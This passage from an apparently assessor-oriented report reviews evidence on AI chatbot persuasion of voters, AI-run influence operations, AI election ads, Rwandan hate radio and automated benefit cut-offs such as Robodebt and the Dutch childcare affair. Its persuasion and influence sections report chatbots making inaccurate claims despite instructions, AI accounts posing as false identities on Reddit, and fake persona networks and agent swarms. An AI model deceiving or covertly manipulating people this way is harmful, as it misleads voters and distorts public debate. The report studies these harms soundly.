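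The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a propaganda office may gain little from tailoring its messages to each reader. A small open-source model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o when a second model, trained for the task, picked the most persuasive of several draft replies. A group with modest resources could do the same and avoid a large developer's safeguards.

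The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 percent as accurate. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. In the most persuasive settings, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent. But when the researchers told one model to make up information, it did not become more persuasive. This suggests that the falsehoods were more a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

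In the *Nature* study, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

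Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. They add that most of the chatbots' statements were accurate, but that they made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

Many people can become slightly warmer towards a candidate without voting for them, so a four-point shift on a scale does not mean that four voters in a hundred changed sides. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes Rand as estimating that one in 25 participants in the US, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, reported a change in how they meant to vote.

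### Expert persuaders, petitions and decay

Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people and whether it can change behaviour. The first, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Everyone argued by text, and the experts could win up to £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. None of the human persuaders did better than the AI average.

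Most of the models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. A model limited to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information.

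When the same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. A campaign that ended the winter before a vote would therefore lose most of the immediate effect, while one run in the last week can rely on most of it.

In the second study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. Seven minutes of conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

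The versions of the chatbot that used facts changed the most minds but were the least effective at gaining petition signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An assessor therefore should not use a study of opinions to predict what people will do, especially if the fear is that a campaign will stir up people who are already hostile to a minority. Signing a petition also takes very little effort, and nobody could ethically run the same experiment on violence.

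### Separating manipulation from persuasion

Most of these experiments measured persuasion, only part of which would count as manipulation. The participants in the two 2025 studies knew they were talking to an AI, and most of the claims they read were accurate. Someone persuaded by a sound argument has not been harmed, even if an AI made the same argument to a million other people.

Some of the conversations were closer to manipulation. A model that invents a statistic deceives its reader, whether or not its operator intended it to. According to Waldron, Rand points out that a model can also mislead with true statements by leaving things out. A rapid stream of claims may weaken people's judgement by leaving them no time to check or answer them, but the researchers did not establish that the models persuaded people this way.

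The size of an effect does not show which kind of influence produced it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) told some participants that their chatbot was an AI and let it pose as a human with others. There was no detectable difference in how much the two groups changed their opinions, although by the definition used here only the second group was deceived.

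An assessor should examine the method separately from the result. Useful evidence includes which claims were false, whether the sender knew, who the sender pretended to be, and whether recipients could have found out the truth in time. Internal instructions are especially valuable because they can reveal deception before anyone has measured its effect, as when an operator tells a model to pose as a local nurse and deny any link to a foreign ministry.

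A group at the University of Zurich tested covert AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. Over several months ending in early 2025, its AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. Some accounts claimed false identities, including that of a rape survivor. The researchers reported in a draft that users credited the AI accounts with changing their minds at several times the usual rate for human commenters. After protests from the forum, they agreed not to publish the study. The result suggests that covert AI persuasion can work outside a paid survey, though this forum's users had asked to hear opposing arguments.

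### Why real effects may be smaller or larger

Outside an experiment, a campaign first has to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 users, of whom 73, less than 1 percent, wrote at least two messages. The researchers thought other campaigns might get an even lower rate because people tend to trust a university.

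Even people who see a message may give it less attention than paid study participants do. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to YouTube. The median estimate was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. These are informed guesses about video, and nobody has produced an equivalent for conversations with a chatbot. Voters also hear from the other side, from their friends and from the news, which may cancel part of the effect.

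*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* explains why reach deserves so much weight. The most widely seen posts often reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical ones, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. An unremarkable falsehood that reaches a whole country can therefore have more effect than a highly persuasive one shared in a small chat group.

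There are also reasons to expect larger effects. Most of the experiments involved one short conversation, whereas a companion chatbot could talk to someone every day for a year and gain their trust. Many researchers told their models to be truthful, which a hostile operator would not do. People in an experiment respond alone, but in ordinary life they repeat what they hear to others who never saw the original message.

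Researchers also disagree about how chatbots compare with existing methods. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements in earlier elections, but Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were no more persuasive than a real campaign advertisement. The difference may come partly from the instructions given to the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' study, which stressed listening and building rapport. In the *Science* study, a similar approach did worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

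### Influence operations and AI personas

AI companies now publish reports on misuse of their models, and these are among the best sources on covert campaigns. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used its Claude models to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media for clients in several countries. The operation used Claude to write posts and to determine when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content had gone viral.

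In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind several influence operations. One operation, probably based in China, had used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them, so that a discussion among fake accounts looked like genuine public interest. OpenAI's investigators did not find that such operations generally gained a larger audience by using AI.

Both companies measured activity and engagement but could not measure changes in belief or behaviour. A report from one developer may also show only part of a campaign, because the operator may have used other companies' models or open models that nobody monitors. Companies have an interest in describing the operations they stopped as unsuccessful, though other sources have also provided few signs of a large audience.

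In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* about "swarms" of AI agents, each with its own memory and identity, that could join online communities and coordinate without constant human direction. Their main concern was false consensus. A person who sees forty apparently unconnected neighbours express the same view may adopt it without hearing any argument. The article is a forecast based on what the technology can do, and it does not estimate how many people such swarms have influenced. It gives assessors a reason to look for coordination between accounts as well as false statements, because every post in a swarm could be accurate or an ordinary opinion.

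### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI-made advertisements regularly appeared on television and social media. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that spending on these advertisements was more than 3,000 times higher than in the 2024 cycle. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

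The $187 million estimate comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Its researchers find ads through news reports, disclaimers and student coders, then add up what sponsors spent to show them. The project acknowledges in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) that this is an undercount, because AI is often impossible to detect and no federal law requires a label. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70 percent of the AI videos identified by October had no disclosure.

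The total also includes many advertisements that deceived nobody. One showed a Senate candidate and three other politicians in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. According to Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026), some campaigns used AI only to improve their visuals, while others made realistic videos of politicians doing things they had never done. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) describes an attack ad against the same Senate candidate that included a fabricated family photograph but carried an AI label. An assessor would have to separate satire and touched-up visuals from fabrications before using the spending figure as evidence of manipulation.

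Nobody in these reports measured whether the advertisements changed votes. NHPR's headline that they did not sway voters rests on the opinions of strategists, who found the advertisements absurd or forgettable. The defeats do not prove that the advertisements had no effect, since a candidate who lost by six points might have lost by seven without them. UA.News reports that researchers at New York University thought such advertisements were more likely to mobilise supporters or raise money than to change anyone's choice of candidate. This fits the petition experiments, but confirming it would require comparing voters who saw an advertisement with similar voters who did not.

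### Hate radio in Rwanda

The strongest statistical evidence that mass media have caused mass killing comes from the Rwandan genocide, which did not involve AI. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence was due to Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi.

Simply comparing listeners with non-listeners would not work, because people who already hated the Tutsi may have been more likely to tune in. In a 2009 draft, the economist, then publishing as Yanagizawa, instead compared similar villages with different radio reception. Rwanda's many hills block radio signals, so one village could receive RTLM while a similar village nearby could not. If the hills had no other connection with violence, any remaining difference in participation between such villages was due to the broadcasts.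 He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted for genocide in each village.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the violence, to the station. Both militia members and ordinary civilians took part more often where reception was better. He also found more militia violence in villages next to those with reception, and estimated that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. People who had heard the broadcasts seem to have drawn in others who had not.

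The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that accounts of the genocide exaggerated the power of RTLM. The station's signal did not cover the whole country, and in many places the killing began before its most violent broadcasts. Straus also interviewed around 200 convicted perpetrators, most of whom did not name radio as their reason for joining in. They more often cited pressure from other men in their community, orders, and fear during the war. He concluded that the broadcasts emboldened extremists and helped them coordinate, but were not a main cause of most of the violence.

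A later objection is that Yanagizawa-Drott knew where people could receive RTLM, but not whether they listened to it. Many households had no radio, and some people preferred other stations. If listening did not follow reception closely, something else about the villages with a clear signal may explain the difference. The finding on neighbouring villages partly answers this, since one listener can pass a message to many people, but it also makes the estimate depend on assumptions about how violence spreads. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of killing, because some local courts may have pursued suspects more thoroughly than others.

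The two accounts overlap, since Straus allowed that radio had some effect and Yanagizawa-Drott attributed only about 10 percent of the violence to it, though even that share of a genocide is an enormous harm. But RTLM broadcast to a country where the army, militias and local officials were already organising the killing, so we cannot infer from the study what the same propaganda would do in a peaceful country. Researchers have found it even harder to isolate the effect of Facebook posts on the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, because no natural barrier separated people who saw the posts from those who did not, as hills did for radio reception in Rwanda.

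### A worked estimate of votes

An assessor can combine the experimental results into a rough estimate of how many votes a campaign might change. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

votes changed = voters × share reached × share of those who switch × share of switches that last

Suppose a foreign agency uses chatbots under false names in a country where 20 million people vote. It holds real conversations with 5 percent of them, or 1 million people. Four percent of those, or 40,000 people, change their voting intention, a rate close to Rand's figure for the United States. If 40 percent of them still hold their new intention on election day, the campaign has changed 16,000 votes.

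The next table varies these inputs, using figures from the studies.

| Scenario | Reached | Switch | Last | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 5% | 4% | 40% | 16,000 |
| Larger effect, as in Canada and Poland | 5% | 10% | 40% | 40,000 |
| Ten months between the conversation and the vote | 5% | 4% | 14% | 5,600 |
| Reach of the paid Meta advertisements, if every voter saw one | 0.88% | 4% | 40% | 2,800 |
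| Real effect only 14% of the experimental one | 5% | 0.56% | 40% | 2,200 |
| All three low figures together | 0.88% | 0.56% | 14% | 140 |

The highest result is almost 300 times the lowest. The share reached, assumed here to be 5 percent, is the least certain input because it depends on the campaign rather than on human psychology. An assessor with access to platform records should replace this figure first.

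Whether 16,000 votes matter depends on the race. Each voter who switches from one leading candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes, so 16,000 switches change it by 32,000, or 0.16 percent of the total. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But the agency would need to switch just over 100,000 voters to overturn a lead of one percentage point, or 200,000 votes. At the starting rates, that would take conversations with more than 6 million people, nearly a third of the electorate.

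Reaching enough voters may be a bigger obstacle to mass manipulation than money. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with about $100 for conventional advertising. At those prices, 16,000 votes would cost around $1 million, which any government could afford. But Chen and colleagues found no way to buy enough conversations for a large campaign.

The result is an estimate of influence, which may not match the harm done because it includes people convinced by accurate arguments. Multiplying it by 19 percent, the share of claims that were inaccurate in the *Science* study, would be wrong because a single conversation can contain both true and false claims, and nobody knows which of them changed the person's mind. The estimate also leaves out campaigns that work in other ways, such as spreading false polling dates, which stops people from voting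 without changing their opinions. Turnout records are better evidence of that effect than any persuasion study.

### Applying the tests to an election and to incitement

Suppose the election in the example is for a national parliament in Europe, the agency's chatbots posed as local residents, and investigators accept the estimate of 16,000 votes. This campaign would not be any of the four atrocity crimes. The voters were deceived, but nobody severely deprived them of a fundamental right because of the group they belong to, and there was no attack on civilians. R2P would become relevant only if the campaign were part of a larger attack, or if there were signs that the dispute over the result could lead to atrocities.

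The *Bradshaw* test is a better fit, but a violation is doubtful on these facts. More than 99.9 percent of votes were unaffected, and everyone could still vote as they wished. The case would be stronger if the false accounts had overwhelmed genuine discussion and the government had done nothing. The judges have not said whether a small effect becomes more serious because it decides a close race. A claim of prohibited intervention would depend on whether deceiving voters amounts to coercion, which is unsettled.

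This leaves the individual rights to form opinions freely and to take part in public affairs. They give the government good reason to expose the false accounts and warn the public, but judges have rarely applied them to this kind of manipulation. The government also has to choose its measures carefully. Romania's annulment of a presidential election over suspected interference itself became controversial.

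In the second case, someone sends a million phones the faked recording that blames a minority for poisoning the water. Other accounts share the addresses of the minority's shops and urge people to "deal with" the owners that night. The duty to act is much clearer in this case, even though the evidence that such messages change behaviour is weaker than the evidence on voting, because researchers cannot test this by experiment.

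One reason is that mob violence usually takes fewer people than changing the result of an election. If a message reaches a million people and one in 10,000 acts on it, 100 people have acted. A hundred changed votes will almost never matter in an electorate of 20 million, but a mob of 100 may be enough to burn down a street. The petition experiments are a further reason for concern, because the chatbots prompted action mainly among people who already agreed with the cause.

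The law also requires different evidence. The shared addresses could give police the knowledge that triggers their duty under the *Osman* test before anyone has moved. Incitement to genocide does not require proof of any effect either. Messages that fall short of incitement may still engage R2P if there are signs that one of the four crimes could follow.

An assessor should use the time that measuring votes would take in an election case to look for those signs. Among the warning signs in the UN's framework, the Rwandan research points especially to armed groups, officials who support them, and a war or crisis that makes people afraid. If none of these is present, a few shops and families may still need urgent protection because of the recording, but it is weak evidence of a coming atrocity. If several are present, it would be a mistake to wait to learn how many people believed the recording.

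The same message can raise both questions. A party might spread the poisoning rumour to win a vote a week later. The assessor should then examine the threat to the minority first, since the police may have only hours to prevent an attack, and investigate the effect on the election separately.

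## Assessing automated economic coercion

A stopped payment is easier to document than a changed opinion, because the agency or bank that stopped it usually has a record of the person, date and amount. But those records often omit the reason for the stop, and several of the legal tests depend on that reason.

### How a cut-off works

Most automated cut-offs begin when software either compares two sets of records, such as benefit claims and tax returns, or scores each person's risk of fraud. The software flags people whose records disagree or whose score is too high. An agency, bank or employer then stops a payment, closes an account or refuses a service, sometimes without anyone looking at the case. The person affected has to find out why and show that the flag was wrong.

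Much of the harm depends on whether officials hear from claimants before or after stopping their payments. A wrongly flagged claimant may spend an afternoon on paperwork if the hearing comes first, but a family without savings may miss the rent if payments stop before anyone reads its appeal. In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. Many had returned from a holiday. The check only compared records and did not need AI. HMRC apologised and promised to contact families before stopping payments in future.

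### Telling coercion from error

Philosophers have tried to define coercion in a way that covers software. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe it as using force, or threatening to make someone worse off, to narrow that person's options without an independent right to do so. One of their examples is ransomware, which locks people out of their own data until they pay. They also warn that a company controlling an essential online service, such as a job market, could threaten to exclude users who refuse to hand over private information.

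The condition about rights matters because governments lawfully use penalties to collect taxes and enforce court judgments. Under a 2023 Russian law, a man who ignores an electronic call-up notice for 20 days can automatically lose the right to drive, borrow money or register property. The law pressures him, but whether that pressure is wrongful depends on the call-up and the severity of the penalties, not on the software.

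An error has no such aim. Neglect begins when officials learn that a system is harming people and leave it running because a repair would be expensive or embarrassing. To distinguish these from coercion, an assessor can ask what people must do to get their money back. If they must send a missing payslip, the cut-off is probably ordinary enforcement, even if it was handled badly. If they must sign a loyalty pledge, drop a complaint or leave the country, it is probably coercion. If nothing they do makes a difference, officials may be punishing them, or nobody may be reading the appeals, and the assessor will need internal messages to find out which.

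### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt told people they had been overpaid benefits and owed the government money. Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her overview. Software spread the income that an employer had reported to the tax office evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, but by law benefits depended on what a person had actually earned each fortnight.

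Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Using simple arithmetic and no AI, the software divides the income by 26 fortnights and records A$1,000 of earnings for each fortnight, including those without work. It then records an overpayment, although the student claimed correctly.

Automation let the government do this on a much larger scale. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year and could ask employers for details. From late 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to disprove the figures themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Staff left their division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. If someone did not reply, the software applied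 the average. By late January 2017, it had produced debts in this way for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

The government collected the money by reducing people's current benefits, taking their tax refunds or sending debt collectors. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. She then could not afford medical care for her sick daughter. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, Holmes identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices and was confident there had been other such tragedies. These findings come from individual cases, so they cannot show how much the scheme raised the death rate among recipients.

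Counts of the victims vary. Holmes wrote that the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a total of A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice* reports that about 433,000 people had illegitimate debts, including those 381,000. The Australian government referred to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

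Officials had early warnings about Robodebt, so it was not simply a mistake. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Holmes concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, but the department continued it for almost three more years. The department disregarded tribunal decisions against averaging and never acted on a 2018 draft opinion from outside lawyers that the method was not permissible.

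Few people have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*, published in March 2026, found that two officials had intentionally misled others, one during preparation of the Cabinet proposal and the other during the Ombudsman's investigation. The Commission cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

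The government wanted to save money, and expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Even so, the individual demands fit London and Heidari's definition of coercion, because the government used penalties to make people pay money it had no legal right to collect. But officials did not choose the victims for their ethnicity, politics or another legally protected identity, so Robodebt falls outside the crime of persecution. The right to social security covers it better, because the government reduced benefits without a lawful basis and gave people little chance to challenge the calculation.

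The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, public access to the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body with the power to audit them. These measures would also make cases of automated economic coercion easier to assess.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch case did involve AI. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays part of parents' childcare costs, introduced a model that scored claims to find those likely to be wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning and reports that a high score immediately suspended a parent's payments and sent the file to a civil servant, who could not see what had produced the score. Parents who asked which document was missing often received no answer. Officials could demand back everything a family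 had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature.

The model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. NL Times reports that it also gave people with low incomes higher risk scores. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later examined data on everyone who had received the benefit in 2014 and 2018, and described the results on the blog of Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. The odds of selection by the model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for people of Dutch descent in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018.

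The institute considered this enough to presume indirect discrimination, which the tax authority would then have to disprove in individual cases. The ratios do not show how much of the difference came from nationality rather than income or other factors.

AI caused only part of the harm. The ratio was even higher, at 16.1, for the CAF anti-fraud programme, in which officials investigated parents in groups. Amnesty also blames harsh laws, rigid officials and a financial incentive, since the tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its new methods.

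The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry had called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice". IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the data protection authority fined the tax authority for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on dual nationality. By the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery operation. Victims had received an average of about €40,400 each after a full assessment.

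Officials running the recovery operation also made mistakes, initially turning away 14,805 parents whom they later recognised as victims. Judges imposed 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and officials missed 14,083 of them. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior minister responsible, aimed to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027.

An assessor would probably classify the affair as discrimination and neglect. The tax authority wanted to catch fraud and recover money, and there is little evidence that it wanted to punish minorities or drive them out. Human rights law does not require such a purpose for a finding of discrimination. A state can violate the ban by using a rule that seriously disadvantages one ethnic group without good reason.

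### Cut-offs aimed at particular people

Governments have used much simpler technology to deliberately pressure people. In April 2025, American news organisations reported that the Trump administration had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to a Social Security database of dead people. Banks and employers use this database to check identities, so being listed could stop someone from working or using a bank account. Officials said they hoped the immigrants would "self-deport". The White House said those listed had links to terrorism or crime. This is a clear example of automated economic coercion because one false entry could lead many organisations to cut a person off, and the government wanted that person to leave.

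People who had lost access to their savings at several rural banks in China tried to protest in Zhengzhou in June 2022. Their COVID-19 health codes turned red, which barred them from public transport and many buildings. City investigators later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without a medical reason, and the city punished five officials. The red codes restricted the depositors' access to services rather than their income, but the method would work equally well with a payment app.

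A sanctions list can have a similar effect on one person. In August 2025, the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, for authorising arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Guillou told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel website had cancelled his hotel booking in France. The American government says it is defending itself and an ally against a court that has no jurisdiction over them. Guillou's supporters regard the sanctions as punishment for a judicial decision.

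None of these cases required AI. The Dutch model was more advanced than any of the tools used in them, but its purpose was much less sinister. An assessor should therefore not judge how dangerous a system is by its sophistication. AI matters more when a government has no list of the people it wants to harm and needs to identify them from faces, messages or purchases.

### AI in screening and benefit decisions

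Banks check customers and payments against sanctions lists, and people with common names often trigger false alarms. In a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield tested whether large language models could do this better than conventional software that looks for similar spellings. On average, the models produced 92 percent fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and detected 11 percent more true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield suggested using them only for difficult cases.

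More accurate AI screening would protect people whom a bank confuses with someone on a list, but it would also make it harder for those on the list to avoid the consequences. This is a benefit when the people listed are arms dealers, but it can increase the harm from coercion when they are journalists.

Evidence on benefit decisions is more mixed. The British welfare department uses machine learning to flag some requests for advance payments, and staff make the final decision. An internal review, published in late 2024 after a freedom of information request, found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in how the model selected people. The department considered the system reasonable and proportionate because staff reviewed each case. The Dutch affair is a reason to doubt that safeguard if staff cannot see why the model flagged someone.

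There is less evidence on AI and account closures. Banks seldom explain why they close an account, and laws against warning suspected money launderers may forbid them to. Under British rules that took effect in April 2026, payment companies generally must give new customers 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing their accounts, with exceptions for suspected crime. A customer whom a bank wrongly suspects of a crime may still never learn why it closed the account.

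### How many people economic pressure kills

The best-known estimate concerns sanctions against whole countries. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates by age group, with and without sanctions, in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021.

Simply comparing death rates in sanctioned and unsanctioned countries would be misleading because governments tend to sanction countries that already have wars, repression or failing economies, all of which can raise the death rate. The researchers tried to correct for this by giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. They also checked whether death rates had started to rise before the sanctions began.

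Researchers attributed about 564,000 deaths a year (95 percent confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000) to unilateral sanctions, which states impose without UN authorisation. The effect was largest among children under five, whose death rate rose by about 9 percent. They compared the annual toll to that of armed conflict. They found no clear effect from UN sanctions, and suggested that this may be because UN members scrutinise them more closely to limit harm to civilians.

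The main objection is that statistical adjustments may not fully separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that lead to them. A government that expels aid agencies and mismanages hospitals may attract sanctions for the same conduct that kills its people. Earlier research also conflicts with the finding on UN sanctions. Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated in 2021 that UN sanctions shortened life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, while American sanctions shortened it by about half a year or less.

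Assessments of economic coercion may rely on false data, as appears to have happened in Iraq. A survey published in 1999 suggested that child mortality had more than doubled while the country was under UN sanctions. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared it with later surveys and concluded in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the figures and that no major rise had occurred.

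Despite these doubts, the *Lancet Global Health* study is a good reason to treat economic pressure as potentially lethal. An assessor cannot use it to estimate how many people will die if a ministry stops their benefits, because sanctions act through imports, currencies and public budgets as well as household income. The study also does not show that anyone intended the deaths, and intent would matter for a charge of extermination.

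### Economic coercion between states

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, defines economic coercion between states. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, as China was blocking trade with Lithuania over the opening of a Taiwanese office there. Under the regulation, economic coercion has three elements:

- A country outside the EU applies, or threatens to apply, a measure that affects trade or investment.
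- It does so to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or abandon a particular act.
- It thereby interferes with a choice that the EU or the member state is entitled to make.

EU institutions also consider how severe and widespread the pressure is, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether the other country is acting on a legitimate concern. If member states agree by a qualified majority that coercion exists, the EU first tries to negotiate. It can then respond with tariffs or with restrictions on services, investment and public contracts.

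A threat is enough under this definition. In January 2026, for example, President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. Some European politicians called for the EU to use the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat within days.

The definition is wider than the customary rule against intervention, which the International Court of Justice did not apply to the American trade embargo in the *Nicaragua* case. It would cover a foreign government that used software to block payments to European exporters until the exporters' government changed its policy. But the regulation protects governments' choices and does not help people whose own state cuts them off.

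At the UN, many developing countries want a much broader prohibition. The General Assembly has repeatedly passed resolutions condemning "unilateral coercive measures", and in 2025 it declared December 4 an international day against them. Supporters rely on a 1970 Assembly declaration that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up its sovereign rights. The United States and EU members vote against these resolutions, which do not bind them. They regard sanctions as a lawful, peaceful response to aggression and human rights abuses.

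One side can describe sanctions as coercion while the other describes the same sanctions as law enforcement. A government that opposes its rivals' sanctions may impose its own, as China did on Lithuania. Because practice is so divided, assessors cannot assume that sanctions are unlawful just because they are unilateral and cause hardship. They have to examine the sanctions' purpose, their effects on people and any treaty between the countries.

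### The same system, by mistake and on purpose

Suppose a country has 4 million benefit claimants, of whom 400,000 belong to one ethnic minority. Its payment system cuts off 400,000 claimants for three months, and each loses $500 a month, for a total of $600 million. This could happen because a faulty update selects claimants at random, or because officials tell the system to select every claimant from the minority.

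A targeted cut-off probably causes more suffering than a random fault, even when the financial loss is the same. When a fault hits one claimant in ten at random, most victims have relatives or neighbours who still have an income and can lend them money. A targeted cut-off takes money from a whole community at once, including the people its members would normally ask for help.

| Duty or crime | Random mistake | Deliberate cut-off of the minority |
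|---|---|---|
| Rights to social security and food | The state must restore payments quickly, explain the error and offer an appeal | The state violates these rights from the first stopped payment, because ethnicity is never a valid ground |
| Ban on discrimination | No violation in the selection, though there may be one if some groups find it harder to appeal | Direct violation |
| Right to life | The state must act once the risk meets the *Osman* test | The same duty, but officials will find it harder to deny that they knew |
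| Persecution | No, because the victims do not share a protected identity | Yes, if the deprivation is severe and the other elements are present, including a link to another crime |
| Extermination | No, because nobody intended to create deadly conditions | Only if officials meant the conditions to kill and people die on a large scale |
| Genocide | No | Only if officials intend to destroy the minority, in whole or in part |
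| R2P | No, unless there are separate signs of an atrocity crime | Yes, if one of the four crimes is under way or likely |

An assessor may not know at first which version is true. If the fault were random, about 40,000 of the 400,000 victims would belong to the minority. If all of them do, chance cannot explain it. But that pattern alone does not prove a hostile purpose, because a badly designed model that uses nationality, surnames or addresses can also produce it. The assessor would need to know who chose those inputs and what effect officials expected them to have.

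A cut-off that began by accident can become deliberate, as with the fraud-detection software discussed earlier. If officials discovered a random fault and restored payments to everyone except the minority, the assessor should judge the minority's loss from then on as a targeted cut-off.

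## Assessing large-scale information control

A government that cuts communications prevents other people from recording what it does next. An assessor may therefore have to judge the harm with much of the evidence missing, whereas a ministry that stops payments leaves records of what it did. The purpose of a shutdown can also be hard to determine, because governments have shut down the internet both to stop students cheating in exams and to hide killings.

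### How governments control information

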